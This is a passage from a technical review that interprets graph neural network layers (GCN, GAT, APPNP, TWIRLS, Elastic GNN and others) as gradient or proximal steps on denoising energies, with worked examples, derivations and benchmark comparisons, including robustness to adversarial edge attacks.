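which is a compromise between a low penalty and staying close to u. To require non-negative features, let φ be zero when every entry of y is at least zero, and infinite otherwise. The result is then the non-negative point nearest to u. It keeps the positive entries and replaces the negative ones with zero, which is exactly what ReLU does. The step size normally multiplies the penalty, but it has no effect on one that is always zero or infinite, so ReLU fits a gradient step of any size.

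Combettes and Pesquet (2018) show in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* that a function of one number is the proximal operator of a convex penalty with its minimum at zero if and only if it never decreases, never changes faster than its input, and maps 0 to 0. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent meet these conditions, as does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor a instead of setting them to zero. Leaky ReLU's penalty on a negative y is (1/a − 1)y²/2, so with a = 0.1 the penalty is 4.5y² and the operator moves −1 to −0.1. GELU, an activation function common in language models, does not meet the conditions because it decreases over part of its input range. Zhang and Zhao are therefore wrong to write that every standard activation function comes from a proximal operator.

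If we add the non-negativity constraint to the ordinary denoising objective, each layer becomes ReLU applied to a gradient step. Yang and colleagues point out that these layers never raise the objective if the step size is small enough. In a follow-up, *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the same group notes that only the first layer matches a GCN layer. Later layers keep a connection to the input, which a GCN lacks, and they add no new weight matrix, whereas each GCN layer has its own.

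A network with proximal activation functions is also not necessarily an optimiser. Combettes and Pesquet studied networks that repeat the same group of layers indefinitely, with proximal activation functions and arbitrary linear maps between them. Under suitable assumptions the features converge, but the limit does not in general minimise any function. For the limit to be a minimiser, the linear part of the layer must also be a gradient step.

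### Weight matrices as learned metrics

The ordinary fidelity term ‖F − S‖² treats all features alike. A symmetric matrix T, with one row and one column per feature, gives a more flexible measure:

tr((F − S)T(F − S)ᵀ)

When T = I, this is the ordinary squared distance. Suppose a node has two features and both are 1 above their input values. The ordinary squared distance is 2. If T has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the measure becomes the squared difference between the two deviations, which is zero, so both features can rise by the same amount without increasing it. Applying the same weighting to differences across edges changes the Dirichlet energy to tr(FᵀLFT).

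When training sets T, the network learns which differences matter. Strictly speaking, T defines a distance only if it has no negative eigenvalues. If it has one, the smoothness term rewards neighbours for differing in the corresponding combination of features. Zhang and Zhao welcome this, because it could help on heterophilic graphs. (They describe the diagonal entries of T as weights on edges, but in their formula T acts on features.)

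With separate matrices for the two terms, the objective is

tr((F − S)T₁(F − S)ᵀ) + c·tr(FᵀLFT₂)

and its gradient is 2(F − S)T₁ + 2cLFT₂. A step of size b, with L written as I − Ã, gives

F(I − 2bT₁ − 2bcT₂) + 2bcÃFT₂ + 2bST₁

Zhang and Zhao's general layer has a term for the previous layer, a term for the neighbours and a term for the input, each with its own matrix, and a proximal operator can follow. Setting both matrices to the identity recovers the gradient step behind APPNP.

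For a layer to be a gradient step, its weight matrices have to be symmetric. *BloomGML* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a graph of two nodes. The message from node 1 to node 2 and the message back must both be derivatives of a single function of the two nodes' features. When both messages multiply features by the same matrix W, as in a GCN, such a function exists only if W equals its transpose.

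### Deriving the GCN layer

Zhang and Zhao assign the GCN the objective

c·tr(FᵀLFT) + c·tr(F(I − T)Fᵀ), with every entry of F at least zero

The gradient of the smooth part is 2cLFT + 2cF(I − T). Replacing L by I − Ã gives

2c(FT − ÃFT + F − FT) = 2c(F − ÃFT)

A step of size 1/(2c) from F therefore leads to F − (F − ÃFT) = ÃFT. The constraint adds the proximal step, and the result is

ReLU(ÃFT)

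which is the GCN layer with T as its weight matrix.

The term with I − T is there to cancel the previous-layer term in the derivation. The two terms are easier to interpret when added together, which gives c(‖F‖² − tr(FᵀÃFT)). This objective penalises large features and rewards agreement between a node's features and the transformed features around it. It does not contain S, so the input matters only as the starting point, and if the objective has a minimum, the all-zero signal attains it. "Denoising" is a loose name for this, since the objective does not refer to any signal that the network should recover.

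The weight matrices of real GCNs are rarely symmetric and often not square. The GCN in Zhang and Zhao's experiments on Cora has two layers and 64 hidden units, so its weight matrices are 1,433 × 64 and 64 × 7, and neither could serve as T. We can build a symmetric T from any W by giving each node space for its old and new features side by side. The features start as (H, 0), and T has W in its upper right block, Wᵀ in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying (H, 0) by this T gives (0, HW). Because this works for every W, the derivation covers any GCN layer but doesn't predict which weights training will find.

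### What the objectives of other networks contain

Zhang and Zhao derive several other networks in the same way. In the table, α is the share of the input in each GCNII layer, γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and Fᵢ and Sᵢ are the rows of F and S for node i. The table omits overall factors that do not affect the minimiser.

| Network | Fidelity term | Smoothness term | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
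| SGC | none | tr(FᵀLFT) | tr(F(I − T)Fᵀ) |
| GCN | none | tr(FᵀLFT) | tr(F(I − T)Fᵀ), and F ≥ 0 |
| JKNet | tr((F − S)T(F − S)ᵀ) | tr(FᵀLF(I − T)) | none |
| GCNII | α·tr((F − S)T(F − S)ᵀ) | (1 − α)·tr(FᵀLFT) | tr(F(I − T)Fᵀ), and F ≥ 0 |
| AirGNN | (1 − γ)·Σ‖Fᵢ − Sᵢ‖ | γ·tr(FᵀLF) | none |

SGC has the GCN's objective without the constraint. Each of its K steps multiplies the signal by Ã and by a matrix T, and SGC's single weight matrix stands for the product of the T matrices. Zhang and Zhao mention that the weight matrix can instead be counted as part of the classifier that follows. T is then the identity, and the objective reduces to the Dirichlet energy, as in the framework of Zhu and colleagues. The same network thus has two objectives, depending on whether the weight matrix is treated as part of the denoiser. This choice also affects the conclusions. Zhang and Zhao argue that a GCN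 does more than smooth because its objective has additional terms, yet they conclude that SGC only smooths, even though one of those terms also appears in their objective for SGC.

In JKNet's objective, the eigenvalues of the matrix T determine whether a combination of features stays close to its input (eigenvalue near 1) or becomes smooth (eigenvalue near 0). Stacking the gradient steps gives a sum of propagated inputs, each with its own weight matrix. JKNet has the same form, but its training sets the weight matrices freely, whereas the derived ones always add up to the identity.

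GCNII is a variant of the GCN built for depth. Its layer is

ReLU(((1 − α)ÃF + αS)T), where T = ξW + (1 − ξ)I

and ξ is a fixed number that determines how far T can move from the identity. A step of size ½ on the objective in the table gives this layer, by the same cancellation as for the GCN. The important difference from the GCN is the fidelity term, which brings the input back at every layer. With T = I and no constraint, the objective is APPNP's. Zhang and Zhao use the fidelity term to explain why GCNII copes better with depth than the GCN does, which is the explanation that the denoising reading already gave for APPNP.

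AirGNN gets an activation-like step from a different source, its fidelity term, which sums the unsquared distances between each node's features and its input. If a node's propagated features are within (1 − γ)/(2γ) of its input, the term's proximal operator returns them exactly to the input. Otherwise, it moves them towards the input by (1 − γ)/(2γ).

If γ = ½, the fixed amount is 0.5. For a node with an input of 10 and a propagated value of 0, an APPNP step with α = ½ gives 5, so the abnormal value still dominates, while the AirGNN step gives 0.5. For a node with an input of 1 and a propagated value of 0.7, the APPNP step gives 0.85, and the AirGNN step returns the node to 1. The squared penalty pulls harder the further a node is from its input, but the unsquared penalty pulls with constant strength, which limits how far abnormal features can move the result.

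Zhang and Zhao inferred this robustness from the objective but did not test it. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) describes the standard test, which replaces the features of randomly chosen test nodes with random numbers from a normal distribution. It counts AirGNN among the best defences of the time, although its own method, which modifies the graph data before prediction, did as well or better. The objective is most informative for AirGNN, because a specific change to one term leads to a specific prediction about the model's behaviour that an experiment can check.

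### Training as a two-level problem

When the objective has learned parameters, training becomes bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The lower-level problem is to find the F that minimises the denoising objective for given values of S, c and the matrices T. The upper-level problem is to choose those values, along with the classifier's weights, so that the resulting F leads to accurate predictions on the labelled nodes. The layers take a fixed number of steps on the lower-level problem, and ordinary training works on the upper-level one by passing gradients back through those steps.

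In APPNP, for example, the propagation steps at the lower level smooth the scores from f, and training at the upper level adjusts f so that the smoothed scores match the labels. Neither level has a clean signal to compare with. Noise here means whatever interferes with classification, and with a learned T, training determines what that is for each combination of features.

Yang and colleagues described training in this way in 2021, and *Bregman Graph Neural Network* (2023) also derives its layers from a lower-level problem. In Zheng and colleagues' strict definition, there is one lower-level energy, no layer may raise it, and the last layer should ideally come close to its minimum.

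Zhang and Zhao's description at first agrees with this definition, since their lower-level problem has one set of matrices and one smoothing weight. But their theorem about a general K-layer network gives every layer its own T₁, T₂, smoothing weight and step size. The GCN derivation requires this flexibility because a GCN has a different weight matrix in each layer. As a result, each layer takes a single step on its own objective, instead of all the layers taking successive steps on the same one.

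The difference appears even in the three-paper example. With one feature, T is a single number. Let c = 1 and S = (1, 0, 0). A GCN layer with T = 0.8 gives (0.400, 0.327, 0) and lowers its objective from 0.600 to 0.089. A second layer with T = 2 gives (0.667, 0.544, 0.267). This layer lowers its own objective from −0.178 to −0.731 but raises the first layer's objective from 0.089 to 0.195.

A layer can raise its own objective, because the derivation uses the step size that cancels the previous-layer term, and a step of that size need not lower the objective. For example, suppose T swaps two features and doubles them. At an isolated node, T turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), and the objective rises from 1 to 4.

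Yang and colleagues partly answer this question by proving that a network whose layers all share the same symmetric weights can reproduce any GCN, including one with different, asymmetric matrices in each layer. Sharing weights therefore need not limit what a network can compute. However, the result concerns a separate network that reproduces the GCN, and does not show that the GCN's own layers are steps on a shared objective.

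If the matrices stay equal to the identity, giving each layer its own step size and smoothing weight has a milder effect, and the whole network is a polynomial in Ã applied to the input. Zhang and Zhao treat GPRGNN, which learns one number per propagation step, as such a case and assign it APPNP's objective.

*Unrolling a Graph-Laplacian Denoiser Realizes Only Compositions of Polynomial Graph Filters* (Hosseini, 2026) proves a similar result for an unrolled image-restoration network that Hosseini helped design. Whatever step sizes and coefficients it learns, the network computes a polynomial of the denoising operator it started from. Hosseini compared it with a polynomial whose coefficients he trained directly, each with 17 parameters. The direct version scored 27.5 decibels on held-out image patches and the unrolled one 26.7, a difference smaller than the variation between the unrolled network's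 runs. The direct version needed 100 training steps to reach a level that took the unrolled one at least 1,200.

In Hosseini's network, different parameter values can produce the same filter, so the learned step sizes do not identify a unique optimisation process. Learning can produce filters that are not polynomials only if it changes the denoising operator itself or a non-linear function comes between the blocks. This suggests that the activation functions and weight matrices account for most of the behaviour of a GCN that an analysis of propagation alone would miss.

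### UGDGNN

Zhang and Zhao also used their general layer to design a network, UGDGNN, short for "unrolled gradient descent GNN". They left out activation functions, citing evidence that these harm deep graph networks. Stacking K of the general layers gives a long expression in many matrices, which they replaced with the simpler

output = Σ γₖ Ãᵏ X(ζₖI + ξₖWₖ), for k from 0 to K

where training sets the numbers γₖ, ζₖ and ξₖ and the matrices Wₖ. SGC, APPNP, GPRGNN and JKNet are special cases. The network can also produce any polynomial filter of order K, so it can strengthen high graph frequencies as well as low ones.

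The experiments compared the network with seven others on seven datasets and averaged ten runs for each. Among the datasets, CS and Physics are co-author graphs, Photo is a graph of products that customers buy together, and ArXiv is a larger citation graph with 169,343 papers.

| Dataset | GCN | GCNII | UGDGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.24% | 84.07% | 84.15% |
| Citeseer | 71.41% | 72.32% | 71.68% |
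| Pubmed | 79.10% | 79.56% | 79.22% |
| CS | 91.76% | 91.03% | 92.18% |
| Physics | 93.71% | 93.79% | 94.14% |
| Photo | 90.37% | 80.01% | 90.49% |
| ArXiv | 69.93% | 70.73% | 70.91% |

UGDGNN had the highest accuracy of the eight networks on four datasets. GCNII was the most accurate on Citeseer and Pubmed, and GPRGNN was the most accurate on Photo, at 91.63%. UGDGNN was more accurate than the GCN on every dataset, but by less than one percentage point each time.

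Differences between laboratories can be larger than that. Yang and colleagues list a plain GCN at 71.74% on the same split of ArXiv, higher than every network in Zhang and Zhao's comparison, including UGDGNN. Zhang and Zhao kept all hidden layers at 64 units to make the comparison fair, and they tuned the depth of most networks but fixed the GCN at two layers. Such choices could easily account for a one-point gap.

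Even a large gain would be weak evidence for the denoising reading, because the final formula no longer has to correspond to gradient steps. The simplification removed the constraints on the weight matrices, so a trained UGDGNN may have weights that no sequence of steps on the original objective could produce. JKNet, which is UGDGNN without the identity matrices, scored 80.98% on Cora, about three points lower than UGDGNN. Zhang and Zhao's reason for including the identity matrices is sensible but unrelated to denoising. They say the matrices keep the learned weights small, which helps a network generalise.

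They also cite GPRGNN's advantage over APPNP as support for their view, since GPRGNN generalises APPNP. GPRGNN scored higher on six of the seven datasets and 0.01 points lower on Physics. But a network with more adjustable weights should do at least as well, whether or not a denoising objective underlies it.

### Weight matrices as part of the signal

*Beyond Graph Convolutional Network* puts the weight matrix in a different place. For a layer with input H and weight matrix W, its objective is

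−tr(FᵀHW) + ½·tr(FᵀLF), with every entry of F at least zero

where L is the Laplacian of a graph without self-loops. The inner product in the first term rewards F for pointing in the same direction as the transformed input HW. The weights thus determine which signal the layer smooths, as in the account by Ma and colleagues, and not how the layer measures distance. W can have any shape and does not need to be symmetric, but every layer solves a new problem. The framework also covers the softmax at the end of a classifier, as the solution of a similar problem in which the entries of F must be probabilities and an entropy term keeps them spread out.

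Using the inner product instead of the squared distance ‖F − HW‖² usually leaves the objective without a minimum. Expanding the squared distance gives the inner product and also a term ‖F‖², which the paper says one can ignore or absorb into the smoothness term. But without ‖F‖², a signal proportional to the square roots of the degrees has zero Dirichlet energy at any size, so if its inner product with HW is positive, scaling it up lowers the objective without limit. The formal solution L⁻¹HW does not exist either, because zero is an eigenvalue of L. The paper reaches the GCN by writing this inverse as the series I + Â + Â² + …, where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, and keeping the first two terms. Restoring ‖F‖² would instead give (I + L)⁻¹HW, the PPNP solution at c = 1.

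The paper's own network, tsGCN, does restore it and also adds a second smoothness term, based on a graph that links nodes with similar features. On Flickr, a social network with 7,575 nodes, tsGCN reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GNN-HF, the best of the other methods, and 51.0% for a GCN. This is a much larger gain than UGDGNN's, but the objective does not explain most of it. The version that reached 79.1% approximates the solution in each layer with a low-rank matrix to save time. A version that computes the matrix inverse exactly reached only 53.3% on Flickr and was less accurate than the approximation on seven of the eight datasets.

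## Is attention a denoising step too?

In a GCN, the weight a node gives to a neighbour depends only on the degrees of the two nodes. An attention layer computes it from their features. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced a layer of this kind, and the network built from it goes by the name GAT. As in a GCN, a learned matrix W first transforms the features of every node. Let xᵢ be the transformed features of node i. The layer gives each neighbour j a score

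eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁·xᵢ + a₂·xⱼ)

where training sets the vectors a₁ and a₂, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. A softmax then turns the scores at node i into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

To compute the new features of node i, a layer takes the weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ over i and its neighbours, then applies an activation function. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W, a₁ and a₂, and joins the results.

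### One smoothing weight per node

Ma and colleagues connect GAT to denoising by letting the smoothing weight vary. They use the Laplacian without degree scaling and give every node i its own weight cᵢ:

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Sᵢ‖² + ½ Σᵢ cᵢ Σⱼ ‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖²

where j runs over the neighbours of i. Each edge appears twice in the second term, once with cᵢ and once with cⱼ, so both ends influence how strongly it smooths. The gradient for node i is

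2(Fᵢ − Sᵢ) + Σⱼ (cᵢ + cⱼ)(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)

At F = S the first part is zero, as in the GCN derivation. A step of size bᵢ from there gives

Fᵢ = Sᵢ − bᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ + cⱼ)(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)

Ma and colleagues choose a separate step size for each node, bᵢ = 1/Σⱼ(cᵢ + cⱼ), where the sum now includes i itself. The terms in Sᵢ then combine to leave

Fᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢ(cᵢ + cⱼ)Sⱼ

This is a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, with weights proportional to cᵢ + cⱼ. Suppose the three papers in the row have c values of 1, 1 and 4. For the middle paper, cᵢ + cⱼ is 2 for the first paper, 2 for itself and 5 for the third. The weights are therefore 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9, so more than half of the middle paper's new value comes from the third paper. If all the cᵢ are equal, every node's new value is a plain average.

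A node's weight on itself comes from the step size, not the objective, because the difference between a node and itself is always zero. A smaller step would keep more of the node's own value.

Ma and colleagues treat a₁·xᵢ and a₂·xⱼ as estimates of cᵢ and cⱼ, which makes GAT's score a learned version of cᵢ + cⱼ. They say their formula "resembles" GAT's, but note that it divides by a sum where GAT uses a softmax. A year later, Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote less carefully that the earlier paper had proved that GAT performs this kind of smoothing.

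### Where the match fails

The sum cᵢ + cⱼ is the same from either end of an edge, but GAT's score generally isn't, because a₁ multiplies the receiving node's features and a₂ the sending node's. A gradient step needs symmetric pulls, for the same reason that Zheng and colleagues' two-node example gave for weight matrices. Separate step sizes can account for some asymmetry, since each one rescales all the weights at its node. If each edge can also have any positive weight, suitable step sizes can account for any asymmetry on a graph without cycles, but generally not around a triangle.

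The softmax changes the role of the receiving node. In the derivation, a large cᵢ evens out the weights. Two neighbours with cⱼ equal to 1 and 3 get weights in the ratio 1 to 2 when cᵢ = 1, and 1 to 1.2 when cᵢ = 9. In GAT, with the same numbers for a₁·xᵢ and a₂·xⱼ, the ratio is 1 to 7.4 in both cases. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) explains that without the LeakyReLU, the receiving node's term adds the same constant to all its scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. With the LeakyReLU, the term affects the weights only when at least one of the sums a₁·xᵢ + a₂·xⱼ is negative. If a₁·xᵢ is −9, both sums are negative, the LeakyReLU shrinks the gap between them to a fifth, and the ratio becomes 1 to 1.5.

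Without the LeakyReLU, GAT's weights are proportional to exp(a₂·xⱼ), and the layer takes an exact gradient step on an objective that weights each edge by exp(a₂·xᵢ)·exp(a₂·xⱼ), up to a constant factor. The edge weight is a product of two node weights instead of a sum. The step is exact only if the features in the exponents stay fixed while F changes, an assumption that the derivation by Ma and colleagues also needs. If cᵢ depended on Fᵢ, the gradient would have an extra term containing the derivative of cᵢ, and GAT has no corresponding term.

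For a single layer, it is defensible to treat GAT's attention scores as constants that define the objective, because GAT computes them from the layer's input before the step begins. But the next layer computes new scores, which define a new objective. Ma and colleagues accept this and describe a deep GAT as solving a series of denoising problems.

An update with softmax weights can still be a gradient step on an energy. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes attention in transformers as one gradient step on a free energy, −T log Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/T), whose gradient is a softmax-weighted average of the gradients of the Eⱼ. The same construction fails for GAT's scores. Without the LeakyReLU, the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(a₁·xᵢ + a₂·xⱼ) with respect to xᵢ is a₁, a fixed vector that does not depend on the neighbours. Even in transformers, attention is not a plain gradient step according to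 *YuriiFormer* (2026), which describes an attention layer as taking a gradient step on an energy of the interactions between tokens, with two learned transformations modulating the step.

### Attention derived from an energy

Yang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from an energy and derived the attention weights from it. Their concern was bad edges. Under the squared penalty, an edge with a difference of 10 costs a hundred times as much as one with a difference of 1, so a few false links can dominate the result. They replaced the penalty to get

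‖F − S‖² + c·Σ ρ(‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖²)

where the sum runs over the edges and ρ is a concave function that never decreases. Concave means that its slope falls or stays the same as the squared difference grows, so each further increase costs no more than the last. There is also a statistical reason for this choice. The squared penalty amounts to assuming that differences across edges follow a normal distribution with the same variance on every edge. Yang and colleagues proved that if the variance is uncertain and can differ between edges, the resulting penalty always has the form ρ, with ρ concave.

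The new energy is harder to minimise, but a concave curve never rises above its tangent lines. If u₀ is the current squared difference across an edge, then for any other squared difference u,

ρ(u) ≤ ρ(u₀) + ρ′(u₀)(u − u₀)

The right-hand side is a constant plus ρ′(u₀) times the squared difference. Replacing ρ by this bound on every edge gives the ordinary denoising objective on a graph with edge weights ρ′(u₀). Iteratively reweighted least squares alternates between computing these weights from the current features and minimising the weighted objective. The edge weights are the attention weights. Because ρ is concave, edges between dissimilar nodes never get more weight than edges between similar ones.

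With ρ(u) = √u, an edge whose endpoints differ by z has u = z², so its penalty is z and its weight is 1/(2z). Let three nodes in a row have input values 0, 1 and 5, and let c = 1. The differences of 1 and 4 give the edges weights of 0.5 and 0.125. Each row of the table after the first gives the minimiser for the weights shown in that row.

| Round | Edge weights | Values | Fidelity term | Sum of differences | Energy |
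|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | (0, 1, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5.000 |
| First | 0.500, 0.125 | (0.359, 1.077, 4.564) | 0.325 | 4.205 | 4.530 |
| Second | 0.696, 0.143 | (0.435, 1.059, 4.506) | 0.437 | 4.071 | 4.508 |
| Limit | 1.000, 0.143 | (0.500, 1.000, 4.500) | 0.500 | 4.000 | 4.500 |

The energy can't rise in any round, because the bound equals the energy at the current features, minimising the bound can't raise the bound, and the energy at the new features is no higher than the bound there. In the first round, minimising the bound lowers it from 5 to 4.603, and the energy at the new features is 4.530.

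The ordinary squared penalty with c = 1 would give (0.875, 1.75, 3.375), which reduces the larger gap from 4 to about 1.6. The square root leaves a gap of 3.5.

Yang and colleagues named their network TWIRLS, for "together with IRLS". Its layers take gradient steps on the weighted objective instead of minimising it fully, and the energy still never rises if the steps are small enough. In their follow-up paper, they add that the process reaches the global minimum when the penalty is convex as a function of z and the slope of ρ changes smoothly enough. The plain square root fails the second condition because its slope, 1/(2z), grows without limit as two nodes become alike. In practice, Yang and colleagues cap the weight for small differences.

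They also show that one can sometimes recover the energy from an attention rule. For features of length 1, weights based on the cosine of the angle between two nodes' features correspond to the penalty z² − z⁴/8, where z is the distance between those features. This works because the cosine, unlike GAT's score, depends only on that distance.

### TWIRLS on attacked and heterophilic graphs

To test TWIRLS under attack, Yang and colleagues used Mettack, an algorithm that alters edges to reduce the accuracy of a stand-in GCN. With 20% of the edges changed, the GCN scored 57.4% on Cora and 60.4% on Citeseer. TWIRLS scored 62.9% and 63.8% without attention, and 70.2% and 70.6% with it. GNNGuard, a network designed for defence, scored about the same as TWIRLS with attention on Cora (70.5%) but lower on Citeseer (65.2%). Since the two versions of TWIRLS differ only in their edge weights, the gain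 of about seven points is good evidence that the weights reduce the influence of bad edges.

The other test used four small graphs in which most edges join nodes of different classes. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the table is an ordinary neural network that does not use the edges.

| Network | Texas | Wisconsin | Actor | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges within a class | 11% | 21% | 22% | 30% |
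| GCN | 59.5% | 59.8% | 30.3% | 57.0% |
| GAT | 58.4% | 55.3% | 26.3% | 58.9% |
| MLP | 81.9% | 85.3% | 35.8% | 81.1% |
| TWIRLS without attention | 81.6% | 82.8% | 37.1% | 83.5% |
| TWIRLS | 84.6% | 86.7% | 37.4% | 86.8% |

TWIRLS beats GAT by more than 25 points on three of the four graphs, but attention accounts for little of that. Yang and colleagues set the smoothing weight c to 0.001 on these graphs, compared with 1 on Cora. At that setting, the version without attention hardly smooths, and its accuracy is within three points of the MLP's on all four. Attention then adds between 0.3 and 3.9 points. Texas and Cornell have only 183 nodes each, and accuracy on them varied by around four to seven points between data splits. The results on these graphs mainly show that smoothing across such edges does harm, and that a small c avoids most of it.

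The networks in these tests also follow the algorithm only loosely. Most of them compute attention weights once, halfway through the propagation steps, so the first half smooths over unweighted edges. On the heterophilic graphs, they also compute the weights before propagation starts. For the attacked graphs, the chosen ρ becomes flat once the difference across an edge passes a threshold, which sets that edge's weight to zero. The slope of this ρ changes abruptly at the threshold, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it, though the result that the energy never rises still does.

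### The absolute-value penalty

With ρ(u) = √u, the penalty on an edge is the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues' Elastic GNN adds this unsquared penalty, summed over edges with weight λ₁, to the fidelity term and the Dirichlet energy, which has weight λ₂. The unsquared penalty favours signals that are constant over large parts of the graph and jump at a few edges. In the example with inputs 0, 1 and 5, raising c to 3 under this penalty gives (1.25, 1.25, 3.5). The first two nodes become exactly equal, and the only remaining difference is across the second edge. The squared penalty with the same c gives (1.425, 1.9, 2.675), which leaves a difference across both edges.

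Elastic GNN has no attention weights. Each layer starts with an APPNP step and then corrects it. For every edge, the network keeps a running total of the differences between its two nodes, caps the total's size at λ₁, and uses the result to pull the nodes together. The cap limits this extra pull, however far apart the nodes are. With λ₁ = 0, the correction vanishes and the network is APPNP. Liu and colleagues proved that the iteration converges to the minimiser for suitable step sizes, including the ones they use.

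"Elastic Graph Neural Networks" also checks whether the final features behave as the objective predicts. It divides the average feature difference across edges between classes by the average difference across edges within a class. On Cora this ratio was 1.57 for APPNP and 2.03 for Elastic GNN, and it was also higher for Elastic GNN on Citeseer and Pubmed. The share of edges on Cora with a difference below 0.1 was 2% for APPNP and 37% for Elastic GNN. The ratio is better evidence, because shrinking all the features would also push more edges below a fixed threshold.

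On unattacked graphs, accuracy was at most 0.6 points higher than APPNP's. Under the same kind of attack that Yang and colleagues used, with 20% of edges changed, adding the unsquared penalty to the squared one raised accuracy from 67.7% to 70.5% on Cora and from 65.5% to 77.5% on a graph of political blogs. It made no real difference on Citeseer. GAT's learned scores gave no protection at this level of attack. GAT was about as accurate as a GCN on those three graphs and nine points worse on Pubmed, although it had beaten the GCN on the first three under milder attacks.

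### Attacks on the network itself

An attack designed for a GCN may miss the weaknesses of another network. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked each network directly. They noted that TWIRLS with the square root and Elastic GNN without its squared term have the same objective, apart from the degree scaling. The two had similar accuracy under attack, even though they use different algorithms and so have very different layers.

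The shared objective also suggests a shared weakness. As in AirGNN, the unsquared penalty pulls with constant strength, here along every edge. If the third input in the example were 50 instead of 5, its edge would still move it by only 0.5. But the pull never disappears, so an attacker who adds ten false edges gets ten times the pull of one. Hou and colleagues therefore designed RUNG, a network whose penalty stops growing at a threshold t. Its edge weight is proportional to 1/z − 1/t below the threshold and zero above it.

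The table gives accuracy on chosen target nodes in a version of Cora. The percentages at the top are the number of edges the attacker may change as a share of the target's degree. TWIRLS-T is a version of TWIRLS that also drops edges above a threshold.

| Network | No attack | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| GAT | 80.7% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
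| TWIRLS | 83.3% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 40.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

The results fit the diagnosis well. TWIRLS withstands small attacks but fails under large ones, where the networks that can give an edge zero weight do much better. In the original TWIRLS experiments, where the attack targeted a GCN, removing the threshold had lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Under the heaviest attacks, even RUNG does slightly worse than a model that ignores the graph.

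### What the weight on an edge means

In TWIRLS, an attention weight measures how closely the current features of two linked nodes agree, not whether the edge between them is genuine. The weight of 0.143 in the example means that the two nodes differ by 3.5. Both nodes share this weight, and anyone who knows ρ and the two feature vectors can recompute it, because the attention has no trained parameters of its own. The features do come from a trained network, so if that network represents a paper poorly, a genuine citation can lose its weight. A false edge can also keep its weight. When Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG, the attack shifted to false edges between nodes with similar features, which the penalty does little to downweight.

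A GAT weight does not measure how well two nodes agree. LeakyReLU is an increasing function, so a node's ranking of its neighbours depends only on a₂·xⱼ, and every node in the graph would rank the same candidates in the same order. If two linked nodes differ in this number, both give more weight to the node with the larger value, even if it is unlike everything around it. Ma and colleagues' derivation and their network ADA-UGNN use node weights cᵢ, which also rate individual nodes rather than pairs. A high GAT weight may therefore mark a node whose features help with classification in general. Veličković and colleagues suggested only that studying the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", by analogy with machine translation. Training chooses the scores to reduce classification error, and nothing guarantees that a layer using them lowers an energy.

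## When do stacked layers smooth node features, and when do they sharpen differences?

The edge weights in APPNP, GAT and TWIRLS are never negative, so a propagation step can ignore a neighbour but cannot move a node's features away from the neighbour's. If layers could do nothing else, an MLP that ignores the edges should beat the network wherever linked nodes tend to differ. This happened on the four heterophilic graphs in the TWIRLS tests. But on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia articles where only 22% of edges join articles of the same class, Di Giovanni and colleagues list 42.8% accuracy for a GCN and 28.8% for an MLP.

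Their explanation is that graph convolutions may or may not smooth node features, depending on the eigenvalues of the weight matrices and on whether each layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

### An energy with two weight matrices

For an input signal S and candidate features F, the energy is

E(F) = tr(FΩFᵀ) − tr(FᵀÃFW) + 2·tr(FᵀSV)

Here Ω, W and V are matrices with one row and one column per feature. The first term depends on each node separately, the second couples linked nodes, and the third ties the features to the input. (Di Giovanni and colleagues leave out the self-loops, but keeping them makes the three-paper example usable.)

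With Ω = (1 + c)I, W = cI and V = −I, this energy is the denoising objective minus the constant ‖S‖². With Ω = W = I and V = 0, it is the Dirichlet energy. In the general version, the matrices are learned, and the eigenvalues of W need not all be positive.

If Ω and W are symmetric, moving against half the gradient with step size τ gives the layer

F ← F + τ(−FΩ + ÃFW − SV)

As τ shrinks towards zero, the layers approach a gradient flow, a continuous process in which the features always move in the direction that lowers E fastest. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that linear networks of this form are gradient flows of E if and only if Ω and W are symmetric.

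One direction follows from differentiating E. The other uses the fact that the mixed second derivatives of any function agree, so the effect of x on the slope in y equals the effect of y on the slope in x. In the layer above, for two linked nodes i and j and two features a and b, feature b at node j affects the change in feature a at node i with strength ÃᵢⱼW_ba. The strength in the other direction is ÃᵢⱼW_ab. Since Ãᵢⱼ is not zero for linked nodes, the two strengths are equal only if W_ab = W_ba. Comparing two features at the same node then gives the same condition for Ω.

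Zheng and colleagues' two-node argument led to the same requirement for a GCN's weight matrix W. The antisymmetric part of W does not affect the energy E. For example, if W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the second term of E is zero for every signal, yet the layer still changes the features.

### Attraction and repulsion

A symmetric W has perpendicular eigenvectors, each a particular combination of features. Let μ be one of its eigenvalues, and let z be the signal obtained by taking the corresponding combination at every node. With Ω and V set to zero, each eigenvector contributes

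μ·(zᵀLz − ‖z‖²)

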